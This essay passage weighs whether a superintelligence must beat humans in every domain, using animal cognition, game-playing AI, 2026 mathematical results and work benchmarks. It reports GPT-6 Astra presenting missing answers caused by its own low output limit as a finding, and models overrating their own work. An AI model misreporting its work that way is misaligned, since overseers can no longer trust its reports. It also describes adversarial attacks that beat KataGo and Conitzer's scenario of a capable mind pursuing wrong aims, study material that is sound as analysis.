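In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom accepts that many animals perform "at superhuman levels in narrow domains", and his first example is bats. This matters for the analogy only if the animals' advantage is in thinking rather than in their senses. The advantage is in an animal's senses if a person would do equally well when given the same information in a form that people can use.

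Dogs most obviously outdo humans at tasks involving smell, but their advantage is mainly in sensing rather than thinking. Lea and Osthaus report that dogs can tell which way a scent trail runs and can distinguish any two people by smell, including identical twins under some conditions. But if a meter showed how strong the scent was at each footprint, a person could probably work out the trail's direction too. Dogs can also learn to group dissimilar smells into a single category, but people do the same with things they see.

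Pigeons are harder to classify. Lea and Osthaus say that pigeons find their way home far better than dogs have in any experiment. Pigeons probably rely partly on senses that we lack, such as a sense of the Earth's magnetic field. But a person left in a strange place with only a compass would know which way was north but not which way was home, so pigeons may also be better than unaided people at some of the thinking that finding the way home requires.

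Kevin Kelly, who rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence, gives the squirrel as an example. He says a squirrel can remember for years exactly where it put several thousand acorns. If so, it has an advantage in memory over a person, unless the person writes the locations down.

The fairest way to compare cognition in humans and animals is to have both look at the same screen. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported such a test with a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared in random places for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the hidden numerals. Ayumu was right nearly 80 per cent of the time and university students about 40 per cent, according to Sohn's *Primate memory showdown*.

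But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice and found that they became as accurate as Ayumu. Collins (2024) recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson later trained two students to do better than Ayumu.

Matsuzawa still maintains in *Primate Memory* that nobody has matched Ayumu's combination of speed and accuracy on a different version of the test, even after a great deal of practice. In this version, nine numerals stay on the screen until the player touches the lowest, and squares then cover the rest. People can usually do this after studying the screen for ten to 20 seconds. Ayumu may be unusual, though, since his mother Ai did only about as well on the briefly displayed numerals as students who were new to the test.

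In a later experiment, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) taught six chimpanzees to put numerals up to 19 in order and compared them with six people. The experiment could not settle the matter because only the chimpanzees did the version that tested memory.

People are well ahead on working memory as a whole. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) conclude in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, and adult humans about seven, give or take two. They put chimpanzees level with children of four or five. Whether people are better than chimpanzees at everything may therefore depend on how finely we divide the domains. People are ahead if working memory counts as one domain, but Ayumu may be ahead if taking in nine numerals at a glance counts as a separate one.

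### Control without being better at everything

The economics writer Noah Smith uses animals to argue that a superintelligence can be uneven. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), he accepts that AI is "jagged" and that people are still better at some things, but says that our advantages over animals are jagged too. He says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and are better at game theory, and that his pet rabbit is much better than he is at telling sounds apart. He adds that if we could make contracts with chimpanzees and rabbits, we might pay them for these services.

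The examples are weaker than the argument. The research on trained people contradicts the general claim about working memory, and the rabbit's advantage is in hearing rather than cognition. Chimpanzees may choose better than people in some competitive games, but that is a small part of strategic thinking. Still, Smith needs only one animal that is better than us at one cognitive task, and the pigeon or the squirrel may be enough. We also already pay for animals' services, in a sense, when police forces feed and house dogs for their sense of smell.

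People are worse than dogs at following a scent, yet they decide where pet dogs live, what those dogs eat and whether they breed. This control is far from complete, because most of the world's dogs are neither pets nor working animals. Lea and Osthaus describe them as village dogs, which live near people and feed partly on what people give them and partly by scavenging. Still, no dog has comparable influence over people's lives.

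Both sides of the dispute about superintelligence can use the comparison with dogs. Human minds are far superior to dogs' minds even though dogs outdo us at some things, so people who accept uneven superiority can argue that a superintelligence need not be ahead in every domain either. Their opponents can reply that dogs outdo us mostly at smelling. If we count only cognitive domains, humans may be better than dogs in nearly all of them, and Bostrom's definition would lead us to expect the same of a superintelligence compared with us.

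The reply works for dogs, but it makes the analogy less useful as a guide to AI. A machine's weaknesses could be cognitive, such as misjudging what a frightened child needs. Our experience with dogs doesn't tell us whether a mind with such weaknesses could still control the lives of others, which would depend on the domains it was weak in.

Our control over animals does not rest on intelligence alone either. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) describes how his rabbit bit his finger by accident, and notes that a tiger could have killed him. Being better at abstract reasoning does little to protect an unarmed person alone with a tiger. People generally choose pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, so that they can train and restrain them. People also keep tigers, but they need fences and tranquilliser darts, which took many people a long time to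 invent.

### Whether we could be the dogs

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used a dog to explain what he meant by a mind that was more than a fast human one. In a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight, but allowed that rewiring the dog's mind first might make a difference.

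Nobody can run this experiment, but Vinge's guess is plausible. If it is right, speed is not what separates us from dogs, and an AI that thought like a person but faster would not surpass us in the way we surpass dogs. It could still master 100 fields in the equivalent of a thousand years of study, at Simon and Chase's ten years per field. It might then match or beat the best person in each field without having a thought that a person could not follow. So being better than humans at everything does not require a gap like the one between humans and dogs.

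The physicist David Deutsch believes that such a gap above us is impossible. He argues that a mind either has the ability to create explanations or lacks it, and that people have it but dogs don't. A mind with this ability can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. A machine might be faster and remember more, but people could use computers to make up the difference.

"In principle" raises the same problem here as it did in Hassabis's comparison of the brain to a Turing machine. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 50 years. That reader couldn't finish a 10-billion-word explanation, even if every sentence in it were easy. A machine might be able to shorten it, but we can't assume that every long explanation has a short version.

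Deutsch's claim is an objection to the argument that we would be unable to understand a superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out a machine that is better than us at everything. A club chess player can understand why a grandmaster's move was good once someone explains it, and still lose every game to the grandmaster.

### Ants in charge of humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is less confident than Deutsch that people can learn to understand everything important. He cites quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively a century after its development. This is rather weak evidence of a limit on human understanding, because physicists use the theory very successfully and teach it to undergraduates. But their success doesn't rule out such a limit.

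Conitzer is mainly interested in whether we could give a superintelligence sensible instructions. Since he is human, he cannot give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got people to serve them. The people do what the ants want, as far as ants can want anything, such as building bridges for the colonies and killing anteaters with spears. When a disease strikes, the people don't know what to do, because the ants had no concept that would have led them to ask for medical research.

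In another version, the people get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release the anteaters beside the ants' colonies and spear them, and sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before they kill it. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

A third version resembles the argument that the weaker partner limits a conversation. The people may study anything, but they may help the ants only by telling them things. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. If the people could have used an antifungal treatment, the ants would not have needed to understand it. The limit on conversation would therefore hold a machine back only if the machine could do nothing but talk, or if the job itself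 was talking, as in negotiation.

Unlike the ants, people can ask for something they cannot describe. A patient who knows no medicine can tell a surgeon to do whatever gives the best chance of recovery. But this request relies heavily on the surgeon's judgement and goodwill, and the anteater farms show what can happen when a more capable mind has the wrong aims.

The ants illustrate AI that is far better than us at everything, but Conitzer also considers AI that is far better in only some ways. It might be able to engineer an organism that killed everyone, yet understand the world less well than we do in other ways and be unable to keep itself running for more than a year. He finds this more realistic than AI that is only slightly better than us at everything.

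He also raises the possibility of a machine that is far ahead of us in every intellectual domain but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to a scientist who knows everything about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. The dog analogy suggests that this gap would not guarantee people a lasting advantage in domains such as comforting a child, because a vet has never been a dog but can still treat a sick dog far better than any other dog could.

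## Tests of AI in games, mathematics and science

Comparisons with mathematicians and dogs can only suggest how uneven a superintelligence's abilities might be. Researchers can also test existing AI systems, which are furthest ahead of people in games and mathematics. People who doubt that a superintelligence would be better at everything usually concede these two fields. But a machine that is far ahead on average can still do worse than a beginner in particular cases.

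### Games

Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2882, which nobody else has equalled. Stockfish, a chess program, is rated above 3600 on lists that testers compile from games between programs. The two scales are not exactly comparable, because top programs hardly ever play people now. If they were, a gap of 720 points would mean that Carlsen could expect to draw about one game in 32 and lose the rest.

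Programs are just as dominant at Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any professional. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program, the adversary, to beat it. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The adversary won every game when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo looked ahead far enough to be superhuman.

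The adversary plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The other two were training KataGo against a series of new adversaries and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but freshly trained adversaries still won roughly 80 to 90 per cent of their games against each defended program. Most of the new attacks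 were variations on the ring.

KataGo is still better at Go than people when averaged over its usual opponents. That average changes once opponents know about the ring, because they can then aim for it in every game. Ismail's theorem about games between people and machines makes the demanding assumption that the person knows the machine's strategy, but Pelrine needed to know only one weakness. Gaps of this kind should matter most where somebody has a reason to look for them, as in negotiation or war, and less in proving theorems, where there is no opponent.

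A gap in ability can also appear in a single-player game. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9 per cent of 3,000 scrambled puzzles that were not in its training data. But it failed on a puzzle that was one move from the solution, and on one that was already solved, where it started moving tiles. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

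The cause was the training data. Only about one random puzzle in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million examples would probably include none. A person learns the easy puzzles first and would find this failure baffling. Large commercial models are trained on far more varied data, and engineers could repair this gap by adding easy puzzles. But they would have to know about the gap first, and a test made of random puzzles would almost certainly have missed it.

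### The mathematical results of 2026

AI has progressed so fast in mathematics this year that several careful assessments were out of date within months. In February, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, and the systems solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In March, Klowden and Tao judged in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) that AI could not yet settle deep conjectures on its own. They described systems that could beat experts on a hard problem and also assert that all odd numbers are prime.

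First Proof's second round, in June, admitted only publicly available models. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. Another system, which let the same model consult rival models when it got stuck, solved six or seven. An AI solved one problem using a method that the problem's setters had thought of but found too tedious to try. The systems also produced a lot of rubbish, which experts had to sort through.

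Famous problems had begun to fall by then.

| Month | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture in geometry | Counterexample |
| August | First non-sofic group, and faster growth of a Ramsey number | Examples |
| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, with an outside force | Example |
| October | Faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths | Algorithms |
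| October | Partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis | Proof |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Proof |

One of the August results concerns Ramsey numbers. Suppose every two people at a party are either friends or strangers. Any party of six must then include three mutual friends or three mutual strangers. With more kinds of relationship, the party may need to be larger to guarantee three people who all have the same relationship to one another. OpenAI's model proved that the necessary size grows faster than exponentially with the number of kinds.

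3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers includes three that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time this takes must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproves this. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The result lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that change alone would save less than 2 per cent of the work, so the result is important for theory but has almost no practical effect. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

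On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model completely solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Computer-checked proofs accompany 42 per cent. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for research at this level. The Straits Times (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026) quotes one mathematician as saying that a human who had produced one of these proofs would receive "an instant Fields Medal".

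The most striking paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. The October paper proved a weaker limit of about x^(7/8). There are about 279 trillion primes below 10^16. Ignoring smaller factors, the estimate could be wrong by up to 100 trillion under the October result, but by only 100 million if the hypothesis is true.

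Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the right statement and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

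Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and people failed to prove it for 167 years before Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians are still working on it by other means. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of them, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 940-page manuscript that he says has many problems. Claude clearly did better than unaided mathematicians, but the proof is weaker evidence about a machine working alone, because Alpöge was involved throughout. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

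Scores on set problems have risen just as steeply. FrontierMath is a collection of original maths problems, many of them very hard, with answers that a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in 2024, leading models solved less than 2 per cent of the problems. By September 2026 they had reached 94 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The test can no longer measure much further progress.

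### What the models do less well

In August 2026, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI was not yet better than people at all of mathematics. He reasoned that models work much faster than people, so if they were also better at every part of the subject, they would be producing far more results.

Gowers noticed that AI's most famous successes in mathematics were nearly all counterexamples, or at least examples of something that nobody had managed to construct. He rejected the obvious explanation that models are good at finding examples and bad at proving general statements, partly because the distinction is blurred. Proving a theorem often means finding something too, such as an intermediate property that links what we know to what we want to prove.

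Gowers's explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts, so they should do well when the best method is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. Experts often told him that a model's solution had amazed them at first but turned out to use an approach that a suitable specialist could have found with a small hint. People should do better when a problem has so many possible approaches that someone must judge early which are worth pursuing, an ability he calls a "nose".

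A rough calculation shows how far speed can replace judgement. Suppose a proof needs a series of correct choices, each from ten options. A mathematician can rule out all but two options at each step, while a machine can rule out none but works a million times faster.

| Steps in the proof | Paths the mathematician tries | Paths the machine tries | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 million | Machine |
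| 8 | 256 | 100 million | Machine |
| 9 | 512 | 1 billion | Mathematician |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1 trillion | Mathematician |

The machine wins on problems of up to eight steps and loses on longer ones. If it learns to rule out half of the options, leaving five, it wins on problems of up to 15 steps. A machine can therefore be ahead on most problems even if it is much worse than a mathematician at judging which options to try, and a modest improvement in that judgement lets it win on much longer problems.

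Gowers had some evidence that the models' judgement was poor. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it suggested approaches that seemed less promising the longer he thought about them. It also repeatedly claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one, and after the fifth time he no longer found this encouraging. He could see why models might be slow to improve, since they learn from finished proofs, which leave out the dead ends, and work fast enough to have little need to avoid dead ends themselves. Nevertheless, he expected them to overcome this problem, probably quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises other coverage for portraying him as a sceptic.

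Much of what he observed has since changed. A large number of results appeared in October. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, although the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis needed a special effort. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples. The most famous result of the year is now a proof of a general statement.

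The October figures cover about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, which produced results on only 9 per cent of them. That would be evidence of a human advantage only if people could solve some of the rest in a comparable time. Nobody had solved them before the model tried, and a machine better than every mathematician at everything might also fail on most of them.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely removes the suspicion that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. For decades, people had named this proof as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI, and a week before it appeared, forecasters did not expect one until 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Even if he is right, that leaves out the many domains that have no definite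 test.

It is harder to say whether models now have the nose that Gowers described. His proposed test was a proof as surprising as the one that settled the cap-set problem in 2016. That proof used a method he had never considered, and mathematicians quickly put the method to other uses. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis probably fails the test, because it describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Nobody knows yet whether the November proof passes. The written version is more than 250,000 pages long, and the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", according to McBurnett.

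We would expect a search with little pruning to produce an enormous proof, but such a proof could also hide a short and beautiful idea. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wants his colleagues to place more value on digesting proofs and less on being first. A machine can be far ahead at proving theorems without being ahead in mathematics as a whole, unless mathematics is defined as only proving theorems and excludes understanding and explaining them.

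### Science

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote in subjects from classics to chemistry. When it appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. No individual could come close to that, since no one has studied all the subjects. A group of specialists, each answering questions in one field, would score much higher than any individual, and the test's makers chose questions that such specialists can answer.

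Research requires judgments that exams don't, such as which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving AI agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to support a general conclusion, but the outcome matches Gowers's impression that the models are better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether it is any good.

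### Whether scores rise together

As the calculation with 20 domains showed, the answer depends largely on whether a machine's abilities rise together. AI researchers have therefore looked for a general factor in models' scores, as psychologists did in people's.

The usual method is principal component analysis. A chart can show each model as a dot, placed by its scores in mathematics and programming. If models that do well in one also do well in the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along it serves as a single overall score, and the share of the total spread in this direction is the "variance explained". The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and it describes what the overall score leaves out. With more tests, the cloud has more dimensions, but the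 method is the same.

For two tests with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8, the first component explains (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90 per cent, of the variance. It would explain 50 per cent even if the tests were unrelated, so the percentage means little unless we know how many tests there were.

Language models have a strong general factor, meaning that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed dozens of models' scores on standard tests and found that the first component explained about 80 per cent of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people. The first three components explained about 97 per cent. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found the same pattern in 591 models on 12 tests.

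Some of the remaining variation in benchmark scores is systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) identifies a second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highly. Models that scored highly on it were good at carrying out tasks as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This pattern looks more like a result of companies' training choices than a law about which abilities go together.

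The general factor supports Scott Alexander's view that a few causes, such as computing power and data, raise many abilities at once. But the figure for models is high partly because researchers compare a mix of old and new, small and large models. In the same way, if we tested children aged five to 18 on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the scores would be closely correlated because older children are better at all three. Among children of the same age, the correlations would be much lower.

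The analysis also says nothing about how models compare with people, as an invented example makes clear.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Calming a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Second model | 70 | 60 | 25 |
| Third model | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Average adult | 55 | 45 | 60 |

The models' scores on different tasks are perfectly correlated, so one component explains all of the variance. Yet every model is better than the average adult at mathematics and programming, and much worse at calming a child.

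### A profile of ten domains

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), compares models with a well-educated adult in ten domains. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that has influenced psychological and educational testing (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Each domain is worth ten points, so a model that matches the adult in all of them scores 100.

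| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Scores rose in seven domains between the two models and stayed the same in three. The most serious weakness in the table is storing long-term memories, where both models scored zero, meaning they could not keep learning from experience. Principal component analysis would not reveal this weakness, because a test on which every model gets the same score adds nothing to the variance.

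The scores are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Some of that improvement would not show up in the scores, because each domain is capped at ten points. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there. The cap is reasonable for a definition of AGI, but a test of superintelligence would also have to measure how far the machine surpasses the adult.

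### What the tests leave out

All of these tests favour tasks whose results are easy to check. FrontierMath needs answers that a computer can mark, and Lean can check 17 million lines. A test of nursery teaching would need observers in real classrooms for months, and some effects on the children might not appear for years. Hardly anyone builds such tests, so a general factor across benchmarks mostly reflects performance on tasks that are easy to check.

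Verifiable tasks are also easier to train on, because a program can grade a model's answers thousands of times an hour. AI is therefore likely to be strongest in the domains that tests measure best, so an average across existing benchmarks will tend to overstate how well it does in other domains.

Even within those domains, a score may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to borrow the methods psychologists developed to study babies and animals, who, like AI, cannot explain how they reach their answers.

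One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out answers with a hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been watching for small, unintended movements that people made when he reached the right number. His score on the original test therefore reflected his skill at reading people rather than doing arithmetic.

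Tests designed for people rely on assumptions about which abilities go together. We can test a medical student on a sample of diseases because someone who understands those probably understands others. A person who can discuss advanced number theory knows that nine is odd and not prime. Mathematicians who marked the first round of First Proof found that they could not make such assumptions about AI. One of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that nobody who knew what the words meant would make some of the models' mistakes.

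Mitchell's objection applies much more to exams than to the proofs. An exam score matters mainly as evidence of how someone will do on other questions, and that inference may fail for a machine whose errors follow a different pattern. A proof that passes every check is correct regardless of how the machine found it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore be better evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics than any benchmark score, but it would be no better than an exam score as evidence of how the machine would handle a frightened child.

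## AI in paid work and everyday life

Few studies test AI on work whose quality people have to judge, such as designing a logo that suits a client or teaching a lesson that holds a class's attention. AI does much worse in most of these studies than in mathematics, though it is catching up fast in some.

### Freelance projects

In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt 240 projects that freelancers have already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a paying client would find it at least as good.

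The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the first results in October 2025. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to the required standard, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.8 per cent. Mantas Mazeika, who led the research, told Tech Brew (2025) that things could look very different in five years, but they looked very different within 13 months.

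| Agent | Share of projects passed | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of the model, which gives about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The three before it come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

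According to The Lowdown Blog (2026), the first agents did poor-quality work on nearly half of the projects and left more than a third incomplete. Nearly one project in five had a basic fault such as a corrupt file. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, blamed many of these failures on the agents' lack of long-term memory and weak grasp of how things look, for instance when they are rotated.

By mid-2026 the faults were subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but also supplied a malformed 3D model that looked nothing like it. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects,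 while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. To catch the mismatch in the bathroom project, the automated judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and AI was still weak at using such programs.

A score of 41.3 per cent is closer to human level than it sounds, because a machine could match a typical professional and still score well below 100 per cent. Suppose a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project. If the judges rated 40 per cent of the pairs as equal and split the rest evenly between the two freelancers, the second would score 70 per cent.

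Agents fail at different projects than we would expect a person to, which the overall score doesn't show. Longer jobs are usually harder for people, but the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours. Yet they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, both of which a skilled professional can do quickly.

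The Remote Labor Index covers only work that begins with a written brief and ends with a set of files. Freelancers also have to find clients, work out what undecided ones want and calm angry ones. Even so, the index is much harder than some other tests that use realistic work. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from many occupations, according to Epoch AI, but it passed 2.5 per cent of the projects in the index.

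### Replacing the staff of a research group

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its normal work, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

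Epoch marked the results against criteria that it would apply to an employee's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, emphasise that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision.

A model can meet most criteria and still complete hardly any tasks, because completing a task requires meeting all of its criteria. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 65 per cent chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. At 82 per cent it will succeed about once in seven attempts, and at 95 per cent about six times in ten. Steady progress on the criteria could therefore produce little useful work for a long time and then a lot of it.

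Some of the failures came from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a crowded chart that was hard to read, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

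The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the result again depends on whom the models are compared with. In the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

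These results come from one small organisation whose own staff set its demanding standards. A new employee could also ask questions and correct a draft, which the models in October could not. On the other hand, the list of tasks leaves out some of AI's successes. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If tasks are removed once AI can do them, AI will always seem to fail at everything on the list.

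### Taste and self-criticism

Ethan Mollick, who helped to popularise the word "jagged", tried Fable 5.2 before its release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. He concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. Its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

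In one test, Mollick told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 cities and counties. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had submitted this plan at the end of a semester. The model estimated a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success, but Mollick stopped the experiment before the business opened, so it tested planning and not selling.

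Mollick also asked the model for a fun website that taught people about poetry, based on a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, with 15 weeks of material and tests. After he complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The model corrected each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not found any of them itself. Mollick thinks the finished site would have taken people months to build, and he found no major errors in it.

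These are one person's impressions, and he wonders whether his own unclear instructions caused some of the trouble. But others have found the same weakness. Epoch's models overrated their own work, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents on freelance projects did too. The Center got better results by adding a second agent to criticise the first as a demanding client would. The weakness resembles the lack of a "nose" for promising ideas that Gowers noticed in mathematics.

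If this is the main weakness left in computer work, a person with good taste working with Fable 5.2 should do better than either alone. In Mollick's tests, a little of his attention was enough to improve the results. On simpler jobs, the model's extra ability may be hardly noticeable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses", even though it passes about twice as many freelance projects.

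### Diagnosis

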